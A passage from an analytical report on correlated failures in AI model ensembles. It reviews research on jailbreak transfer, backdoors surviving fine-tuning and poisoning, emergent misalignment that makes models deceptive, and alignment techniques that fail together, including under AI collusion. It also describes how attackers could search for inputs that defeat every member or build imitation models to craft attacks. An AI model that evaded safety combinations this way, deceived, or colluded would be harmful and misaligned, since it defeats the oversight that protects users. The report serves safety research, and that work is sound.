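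Angell and colleagues also tested whether making two models more alike makes their weaknesses more alike. They trained a student model from one family on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, together with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. Among the three pairs of models tested, the largest change in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that the number of neighbours in common rose from about 44 in every 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the student became more likely to work on the teacher. The teacher had not changed, so the student's weaknesses must have become a better guide to the teacher's.

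Two ensemble members from different companies may therefore resist different jailbreaks at first, then become more alike if both learn from the same teacher, even when the training data has nothing to do with safety. Training a student on a teacher from its own family barely changed how similar the two were, perhaps because they were already so alike.

For a related reason, Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to be less useful against jailbreaks than against backdoors. The method works only if enough of the combined models behave safely on a given input, and some jailbreaks work on many current models, whoever trained them. The researchers conclude that safety training would have to improve first.

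### When an attacker chooses the input

The co-failure rate, β, describes inputs that aren't chosen to exploit the ensemble's weaknesses. Suppose three members each fail independently on 1% of inputs, so that all three fail on one input in a million. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests a day would encounter such an input about once every three years. An attacker who uses a program to try a million random inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then send that input repeatedly, which raises the failure rate under attack to close to 100%.

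Correlated failures shorten the search for an input on which every member fails. In the earlier example of an inherited defect, all three members failed on 0.3% of inputs, so a thousand random attempts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such input.

Attackers also don't have to search at random. If they can see how each member responds, they can look for something that defeats the first member, then the second, and so on, and try to combine these parts in one input. Even if three members fail fully independently, each on 1% of attempts, finding a part that defeats one of them takes only about 100 attempts on average. If the parts don't interfere with one another, the attacker needs about 300 attempts in total, compared with about a million for a random search. Parts often will interfere, so the true number probably lies between the two.

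Keeping the members' individual answers private makes such a search harder but may not prevent it. The student models in Angell's experiment also served as stand-ins for their teachers. Attacks optimised against a student worked better on its teacher than attacks optimised against the same student before it had learned from the teacher. An attacker could therefore ask the real model only harmless questions, train an imitation on its answers, and develop attacks against the imitation.

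A determined attacker can therefore succeed even when the average correlation is low. A more relevant measure is the effort needed to find one input that defeats enough members to get past the combination rule. This effort can differ greatly between two ensembles with the same β, because the shared failures in one may follow a pattern that is easy to guess.

### Backdoors in one member

Backdoors are the most promising case for masking because a backdoor starts out as a defect in a particular model, and members without it should behave normally when the trigger appears. Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker using a backdoor to defeat consensus sampling must plant the same one in more than k − s of the k members, where s is the number of members the designers expect to be sound. With five members and s = 3, the attacker must plant it in at least three.

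*CleanGen* (2024) describes a defence that comes close to a complementation test. A backdoored model tends to give unusually high probabilities to the words its attacker wants. As the model writes, CleanGen compares its probabilities with those of a second, often less capable model, and replaces suspicious words with the second model's choices. The defence worked with second models built on several different base models, and even with a second model that had a backdoor, as long as the two backdoors were different.

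That result matches a cross between two lines with defects in different genes. The experiment did not include the other half of the complementation test, in which both models have the same backdoor. The CleanGen paper assumes that the two models do not respond to the same trigger and acknowledges that the defence might fail if they do.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) examines a harsher situation, in which an attacker controls some of the agents in a group. A manager model assembles the final answer from each group's output. When a group's only agent was malicious, the attack succeeded every time, because its answer reached the manager unchecked. Larger groups could tolerate some malicious agents, though attacks succeeded more often as their number rose. Drawing the agents from a wider range of language models made the system more secure.

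### Backdoors that several members inherit

Combining models may not mask a backdoor if the members all inherited it from the same base model. Such backdoors can survive fine-tuning, and two further experiments suggest that the chance of survival depends heavily on the attack. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a language model reveal its confidential instructions, then fine-tuned the model on clean data for sorting news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted articles almost as accurately as one that started clean (91.55% compared with 91.68%).

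*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports much higher survival rates for a backdoor designed to withstand later training in models that control robots. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 95.3% of the time in one simulated environment, 91.7% in another and 79.8% on real robots. An older attack survived at rates of only 32–39%.

The survival rate affects how well the combination rule can still block dangerous actions. Suppose three members have all inherited a backdoor that can make them approve a dangerous action, and that they respond to the trigger independently. If each approves 40% of the time, the action gets through in 35% of cases under a majority vote and 6% if any member can veto it. If each approves 95% of the time, those figures rise to 99% and 86%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since the members would all be responding to the same trigger.

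Members with different base models can inherit the same backdoor from shared training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. Planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every model and dataset size. An attacker who places enough documents on the public web might therefore affect every developer that collects them, whatever the size of its models. The experiment did not test models from different developers, who may filter the same pages differently.

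Learning from the same teacher is a third way that models can come to share a failure. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor in image classifiers that passes from teacher to student even when every training image is clean. In a conventional backdoor, the internal features that respond to the trigger are almost inactive on ordinary images, so a student learns little about them. This backdoor uses features that the teacher also relies on for ordinary images, so the student learns them too. As with subliminal learning, inspecting the training examples may not reveal what several students have inherited.

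The same question arises when developers try to remove a backdoor from a model by merging it with a clean one. *Lethe* (2025) makes the clean partner by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a little trustworthy data. This makes sense if the attacker added the backdoor after pretraining, but if it was added during pretraining, the partner would start with the same backdoor.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training data

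In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with security flaws and found that it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from a different company, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the flawed code as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and found a similar effect from training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

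If the same data misaligns unrelated models, the defect comes from the data, and choosing models from different families will not keep it out of the ensemble. Several later studies have tested this, with mixed results.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models from four families. They trained one version of each model on flawed code and another on secure code, using two seeds for each, and compared how the versions completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on flawed code with both seeds. Three others showed this effect with one seed, and seven showed it with neither.

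Training on reckless medical advice had a far more consistent effect, making all 12 models significantly more misaligned. This may partly reflect ordinary learning, because many of the test sentences concerned harm and safety, subjects close to that of the training data. Seven of the 12 models also did worse on a separate test of truthfulness.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with this overlap by removing test questions on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on up to 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Their score for each behaviour is

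(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves in every test case. If a model deceives in 50% of test cases before training and 70% afterwards, its score is 0.4. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Telling users what they want to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
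| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Models from four families became more deceptive after training on the same data. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers, for 12 of the datasets, hardly changed. Both results suggest that the bad answers in the data cause the defect.

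The model still matters a great deal. Qwen3-32B changed substantially, while Qwen3.8-27B, from the same maker, barely changed. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be an artefact, because the fine-tuning method reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. At the other end of the table, Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost skill. Each figure comes from a single seed per dataset.

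The two large studies disagree about whether model size matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found stronger effects in larger models, with training on flawed code causing consistent misalignment only above 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's result, since training on flawed code made all four large models it tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, less aligned.

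Other experiments found little or no misalignment. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of harmful advice, each mixed half and half with ordinary conversation. The Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18% of the time after training on risky financial advice, but the other five combinations of model and advice had a negligible effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson's study of open models, in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned and two model families did not differ significantly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle because seemingly minor properties of the training data could produce or remove it.

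The evidence suggests that bad data can misalign unrelated models but does not always do so. In the genetic analogy, bad data would be like poor soil, which stunts unrelated plants, though some varieties tolerate it better.

None of these studies measured how often two misaligned models misbehave on the same input. The models in the table developed different failures, so one might sometimes mask another's. After the same training, Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive but hardly more inclined to flatter users, while Ministral became worse in both respects. Keeping at least one model in the combination away from the suspect data is probably more dependable than relying on such differences, since the control models trained on good answers stayed close to normal.

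### High-risk clinical errors

Medical questions allow a more direct test, because researchers can count how often an ensemble's members all choose the same wrong answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked every answer option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error.

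The team tested four ensembles, each made up of three models that decided by majority vote, under three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the question. In the second, they also received text from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. In the third, they received a clinician's explanation supporting the correct answer, with one distracting sentence added. The table covers the first two conditions. An error is unanimous if all three models chose the same wrong option. The last ensemble's unanimous-error figures were derived from the averages over all four ensembles, which were 5.9% and 6.5%.

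| Members | Accuracy, question only | Unanimous errors, question only | Accuracy with reference text | Unanimous errors with reference text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 86.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3-675B, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 7.0% | 87.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-Large-3-675B | 80.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% |

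With the reference text, the second ensemble was wrong on 26 questions, and on 18 of them all its members chose the same wrong option. Doctors who trusted an answer because the models agreed would have been misled on those 18.

The third ensemble consists of three sizes of one model, so shared ancestry should give it the most unanimous errors. It did have the most when the models were given only the question. With the reference text, though, it tied for the fewest, and the second ensemble, whose models come from three different companies, had the most. Half a percentage point is one question, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

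Every model received the same reference text, which gave the ensemble members a new common source of error. The four ensembles made 47 unanimous errors in total without the text and 52 with it, a difference too small to show that sharing it caused harm. Unanimous errors were rarer with the clinician's explanation, at 2% for the first two ensembles. The clinician knew the answer when writing it, so this result shows what excellent information could achieve rather than what a hospital could expect.

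Not every unanimous error is dangerous. When given the reference text, the second ensemble made high-risk errors on only 5% of questions, so its models made unanimous errors that were not high-risk on at least 4% of questions.

Wind and colleagues' results for individual questions show more clearly how much the dangerous mistakes overlap. When the models saw only the question, they made high-risk errors 12% of the time. Fifteen of the 200 questions accounted for nearly half of these errors, and on the worst question, 33 of the 34 models made one. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, such uneven difficulty must produce shared failures. The counts for those 15 questions alone imply that an average pair of models would both make a high-risk error on about 4.1% of all 200 questions. If the errors were independent and spread evenly, the figure would be 1.4%.

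Voting ensembles performed better than the average model, but across the 12 combinations of ensemble and condition, they were on average slightly less accurate than their best member and made slightly more high-risk errors. Weighting votes by confidence would probably not help much. Wind and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from how consistently it repeated its answer. When the models saw only the question, their confidence averaged 88% for high-risk errors and 95% for correct answers.

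### Goals acquired in ordinary training

The most serious hidden defect might be a goal that a model acquires during ordinary training against its developers' intentions. An ensemble could mask this defect if another training run produced a different goal or no conflicting goal. The essay on mixed deployment in an earlier section had to assume a probability that all its models would scheme together, and its result depended largely on that probability.

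The closest experimental evidence comes from narrow fine-tuning, which is a different process. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, three of the 12 models showed a significant effect with only one of the two seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the versions trained on flawed and secure code was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second was significant. The seed therefore seems to have changed the strength of the effect but not its direction. The same seed produced the larger effect in all five models that showed the effect with either seed. This would happen about once in 16 times if the seed made no difference, so it may well be chance.

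Two seeds per model are too few to estimate how often a defect would appear in one run but not another. Broad misalignment after training on flawed code may also be a poor proxy for a goal that develops over months of ordinary training. Reward models with different pretraining seeds still led to some of the same kinds of reward hacking. If the same is true of goals, a new seed would change some of them but not others.

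### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Without direct measurements, one can still ask whether the methods developers use to prevent misaligned goals would fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2026) did this for seven techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They start from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Like combining models in an ensemble, combining protections adds little safety if they tend to fail together.

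Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback, from another AI applying written principles in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and from a less capable supervisor in weak-to-strong training. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters internal signals linked to traits such as dishonesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results.

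Dung and Mai judged each technique against seven conditions. "Yes" in the table means the technique may fail under that condition.

| Technique | Developers unwilling to pay for safety | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Deception emerges early | AIs collude | Narrow data causes broad misalignment | Checking work is as hard as doing it | Safety training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
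| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

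The three feedback methods are the easiest to adopt, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to a common training process, in which developers pretrain a model and then adjust its behaviour. Companies that follow this process could use different data and base models and still produce models that fail under the same conditions.

Debate and representation engineering come closest to complementing each other. Representation engineering may fail if deception emerges early, and debate is meant to expose such deception. Debate also has several weaknesses that representation engineering lacks. Both depend on safety training generalising well, so combining them would not remove the risk that it generalises poorly. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, or that the two techniques can be combined in practice.

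The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are open to dispute. They rate iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion in the table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. The table also doesn't measure whether failures are correlated. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to early deception but fail in different models or on different inputs. The analysis is most useful as a warning that varying the base model does not remove one kind of shared ancestry, the training method.

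### Prospects for masking, by type of failure

The table assumes a combination rule that lets sound members block a harmful output.

| Failure | Likely source | Evidence that models share it | Prospect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Similar internal representations, and attackers who search for inputs that work widely | Strong: very similar models never had low transfer scores, and some dissimilar ones had high scores | Poor against a determined attacker, better against attacks aimed at one model |
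| Backdoor planted in one member | Tampering with that member's own training | Little, unless the attacker reaches several members | Good if enough members are untouched |
| Backdoor from a common base model, dataset or teacher | Tampering before the members' training diverged | Strong for base models, which passed on backdoors at rates of 40–95% after fine-tuning; less direct for shared web data | Poor unless enough members lack the tampered source |
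| Broad misalignment from narrow data | Bad examples, with large differences in susceptibility | Mixed: the same data misaligned several families in some studies and had little effect in others | Fair if some members never trained on the data |
| High-risk clinical error | Questions that are hard for most models, and perhaps shared training data | Strong: 15 of 200 questions produced nearly half of all high-risk errors | Limited: voting beat the average model but not the best one |
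| Misaligned goal from ordinary training | Unknown; possibly the training method | Indirect: results for two seeds after narrow fine-tuning, and judgements about shared weaknesses | Uncertain |

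## Can independence be shown before it is relied on?

Suppose tests show that two members each fail on about one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on about one input in a million. The tests support the first figure, but the second also requires the failures to be almost exactly independent. By the joint-failure formula, an error correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint failure rate to two in a million, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 300 in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the same two figures, one in 1,000 and one in a million, to warn engineers against simply multiplying the failure rates of two safety systems.

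### Testing the pair directly

The direct way to check the claim is to run both models on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. If the true joint failure rate is β, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n random inputs is (1 − β)^n. For a rate of one in a million and three million inputs, this chance is about 5%, and it is smaller for any higher rate. Three million trials without a joint failure therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in a million. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the engineering standard IEC 61508 that follows the same rule, requiring 300,000 failure-free trials for a rate of one in 100,000.

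Each joint failure during the test raises the number of trials needed.

| Joint failures seen | Trials to show β is below 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show β is below 1 in 100,000 | Trials to show β is below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 | 6.3 million |

Three million is a minimum, because even a pair with fully independent failures would usually not pass. Its true joint failure rate is one in a million, so it would average three joint failures during the test and have only a 5% chance of finishing without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, a pair would need a true joint failure rate of about one in 28 million.

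Testers can save some work by running the second member only on inputs where the first has failed. They need about 3,000 such inputs to show that the second fails on at most one in 1,000 of them. But the first member fails on only about one input in 1,000, so collecting 3,000 failures still takes about three million inputs.

Smaller tests are useful for ruling out strong correlation. The next table assumes that each member fails on exactly one input in 1,000.

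| Error correlation to rule out | Joint failure rate it implies | Trials needed without a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 301 in a million | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 101 in a million | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 in a million | 270,000 |
| 0.001 | 2 in a million | 1.5 million |

A developer could therefore find out with fairly little effort whether two members are badly correlated, but not whether they are independent. All these figures hold only if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs met in use and no attacker is choosing them.

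### Butler and Finelli's argument

Some systems must fail far less often than once in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can establish such low failure rates for software that controls things like aircraft. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it fails would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

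Running several versions and taking a majority vote could get round this, but how much it helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the chance of a wrong majority is then about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the same individual failure rates allow that chance to be anything from zero to about 1% per hour.

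A majority vote of three fails whenever any two versions fail together, so it fails at least as often as the pair with the highest joint failure rate. Showing that the system meets its target therefore requires showing that every pair's joint failure rate meets it too. Measuring those rates directly takes about as long as testing the whole system, which voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

Butler and Finelli give an example of how a long test can mislead. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would estimate a failure rate over 300 times lower than the true one.

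A formula that predicted joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure would help, but checking that it still worked at extremely low failure rates would take as long as measuring joint failures directly. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence for programs that fail fairly often, but in Butler and Finelli's view, no experiment could confirm it for programs that hardly ever fail.

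Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and considered whether a good record on earlier projects could supply the missing evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, so a team that had produced nearly independent versions on ten projects in a row would still have about a one-in-twelve chance of failing to do so on the next.

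### How far the argument applies to AI models

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that receives an input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They don't pursue this exception because real-time control systems receive inputs more often than that. Some AI ensembles might receive them rarely enough, such as one that approves a company's largest payments.

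AI models are also easy to copy, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. At ten seconds per trial, 1,000 copies of a pair of models would complete three million trials in a little over eight hours. Three billion trials, enough for a claim of one in a billion, would take nearly a year.

Judging the answers is probably harder. At a minute each, a person would need 50,000 hours to check three million answers. Testers can avoid this by using only requests they already know are dangerous, because a computer can then count how often both members approve. But then they need three million realistic dangerous requests.

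Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics because the calculations assume that a program has the same chance of failing on every trial, which they think is usually untrue. A program with a 16-bit counter could work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. One that mishandles 29 February could run for almost four years without a fault. They also mention hidden features that a malicious developer sets to appear only under chosen conditions, and these closely resemble backdoors. If they are right, a long run without failures is even weaker evidence than the tables above suggest.

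They are more optimistic about other kinds of evidence. In nearly 30 years, no passenger jet has been destroyed in service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. They also recommend mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, and Tudor's company develops tools for doing this.

Neither kind of evidence is easy to obtain for AI models. A proof requires a precise statement of what the model should do, and Daniels and Tudor regard faulty requirements as the weak point even in aircraft software. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. A service record generally has to start again with each new version of a program, and developers replace AI models often.

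### A second member that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby offer a partial solution to the problem, drawn from work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show only that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup has no software and is much simpler, so it may contain no design fault.

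Call the main system A and the backup B. The plant fails to shut down only if both fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. Whether A fails depends on the particular demand, but whether B has a fault does not. For given values of the two probabilities, it is therefore legitimate to multiply them:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B has a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. This bound doesn't assume that A and B fail on different demands. In practice, assessors are unsure of both probabilities, and their doubts about the two may be connected, which complicates the full calculation.

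Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, stress that the bound applies only in special cases, where B is simple enough to be plausibly perfect. A fixed rule that blocks all payments above a certain amount might qualify, but a second large language model would not, because it would inevitably miss some dangerous requests.

Diversity may still bring a large benefit when independence has been ruled out, but engineers can't calculate that benefit by multiplying failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Airbus flight controls use separately designed software and have a very long service record, apparently with no critical failure where the designs were diverse.

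### A confidence bound on the co-failure rate

A developer can test the members on questions with known answers, count how often they all fail on the same question, and calculate a range for the true co-failure rate, β. Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that works even when the count is small. For the mathematics test in which every model failed on 17 of 330 problems, the interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. If the true rate were 8.1%, a count of 17 or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 3.0%, a count of 17 or higher would be equally rare.

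Chen uses the lower limit to judge whether combining models is worthwhile. If all the models fail together on at least 3.0% of problems, no method of choosing among their answers can be more than 97.0% accurate. The best single model scored 83.6%, so the possible gain is at most 13.4 percentage points. For a safety claim, the upper limit matters because the concern is how often the ensemble might fail. A cautious developer would have to assume a rate of 8.1% here.

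Finding no co-failures in a test also does not show that their true rate is zero. In the multiple-choice science test, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one model. Solving (1 − β)^130 = 0.025 for the co-failure rate β gives an upper limit of about 2.8%, so the test cannot exclude a rate of one question in 36.

### Finding shared errors without correct answers

In ordinary use, nobody knows the correct answers in advance. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing those answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

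The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims. The rate of false agreement, which is how often both models accept the same false claim, cannot be lower than this. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The false agreement rate is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. The check proves that the models share six errors without requiring us to know which claims are true, but it misses the other four.

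The missed errors include cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and look the same as those of two models that are both right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can raise the lower bound from the models' verdicts alone unless it assumes something about which claims are true.

One older statistical method estimates error rates from how often models agree, but it assumes their errors are independent once the truth is known. When Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate the maximum rate of false agreement on film reviews, the true rate was usually higher than the estimate.

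The researchers tested the floor on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. When the models answered yes or no, the floor at first captured 71–98% of false agreement, but much of this came from a tendency to answer "yes" to everything. Correcting for that tendency lowered the figure to 30–78%.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal signals whether a claim is true. On three of the four datasets, the floor captured only 5–39% of the probes' false agreement, because the probes contradicted themselves less often. A low floor may therefore mean that two models share few errors, or only that their shared errors are consistent. A hidden defect that made several models give the same consistent wrong answer would not raise the floor.

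Confidence can help find some of the errors that the floor misses. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by the confidence of the less certain probe. Of the least confident tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection.

### Why a different family barely helped

The same 15 models can be used to test the common advice to combine models from different families. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

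The main reason is that the individual models were often wrong. With the first type of probe, their error rates averaged about 21%, and two models that inaccurate will often accept the same false claim by chance. Gorbett and colleagues separated the two causes in a comparison limited to families with more than one model.

| Share of false claims that both models accept | Same family | Different families |
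|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Choosing a different family reduced only the second row, which made up about half of the total. That reduction is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared models of similar size.

For rare defects, almost all joint failures come from correlation, so the same change would matter somewhat more. If each member failed on one input in 1,000, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the joint failure rate by 28%, from about 361 to 261 in a million. The lower rate would still be about 260 times the rate expected if failures were independent.

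False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across combinations of model pair and dataset, a far larger difference than that between families. Measuring false agreement for a particular pair on realistic inputs is therefore likely to be more informative than knowing who made the models.

### A complementation test for AI models

Geneticists cross two defective lines to see whether the offspring are normal. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI models by training models with known defects, pairing them with more or less closely related models, and recording whether each pair shows the defect when the two are combined by a fixed rule.

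Suppose two models judge payment requests and either can veto a payment, so a fraudulent payment goes through only if both approve it. The experimenters would train a defect into each model by fine-tuning it on mostly correct decisions and some fraudulent payments labelled as safe. They would stop when the model approved about 1% of the fraudulent requests in a separate set. They would know the source of the defect but would not choose which new requests it affected, so they could measure how often both models approved the same fraudulent request. The results would apply most directly to defects that come from bad data, and perhaps less to goals that a model acquires in ordinary training.

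Forty small base models would be enough to cover four degrees of relation. Each would start from its own random weights, and 20 would be trained on one collection of text and 20 on another.

| What the two members share | What differs | How to form 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and bad examples | Fine-tuning seed | Two versions of each base model from the first collection |
| Base model | Fine-tuning seed and bad examples | Two versions of each base model from the first collection |
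| Pretraining text | Starting weights, fine-tuning seed and bad examples | Ten pairs of base models from each collection |
| Only the architecture and task | Everything above, and the pretraining text | One base model from each collection |

Each pair that shares a base model needs a different base model from the other pairs. If all 20 pairs came from a single base model, the experiment would measure only that model's quirks. The last row would still be a limited test of different data, because it uses just two collections of text.

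The experiment also needs pairs with predictable results. Clean members would learn from the same payment requests with correct labels. Other members would have a backdoor that makes them approve any payment containing a particular phrase.

| Control pair | Expected result under the veto | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One defective and one clean member | The pair blocks nearly all fraud | The clean member misses the same requests, so it cannot mask the defect |
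| Two clean members | Very few joint approvals | Some requests are hard for every model |
| Two members with the same backdoor | The phrase gets fraud through | The backdoor did not take hold |
| Two members with different backdoors | Neither phrase gets fraud through | The backdoors overlap or are not specific |

Each pair could judge 20,000 fraudulent requests, so a member with a 1% failure rate would fail on about 200. Nogueira and colleagues provide a suitable way to analyse the results. If two members fail on F₁ and F₂ of T inputs, the expected number of shared failures by chance is F₁F₂/T, here 200 × 200/20,000, or two. The standard deviation is about 1.4, so ten shared failures would be nearly six standard deviations above chance, even though the error correlation would be only 0.04. For a defect that shows on 0.1% of inputs, the same precision would take 200,000 requests.

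The number of pairs also matters, because pairs with the same degree of relation can differ a good deal. If the correlation varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is only a guess, 20 pairs at each degree of relation would estimate the average to within about 0.07. The experiment would then have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 between two degrees. A small pilot could measure the standard deviation.

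Earlier work has covered parts of this design. Nogueira and colleagues' study of AI-written programs had related and unrelated groups and a fixed majority vote, but its faults were natural rather than planted. Shared failures averaged about two standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.4 on unusual inputs. The extra overlap between programs from the same model roughly doubled on unusual inputs, which suggests that the experiment should include many such inputs. The CleanGen experiments paired models that had different backdoors, but not models that had the same one.

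If the average correlation were below 0.05 even for pairs with a common base model, a veto would remove at least 94% of a member's failures. This would strongly support the view that separate training is enough. A correlation above 0.3 in the most distant pairs would support the view that separately built systems fail together, since a veto would then remove less than 70% of a member's failures. The clean pairs would show how much of that correlation came from hard requests. If the correlation fell steadily from the closest pairs to the most distant, separate training would be enough only for members with little shared ancestry.

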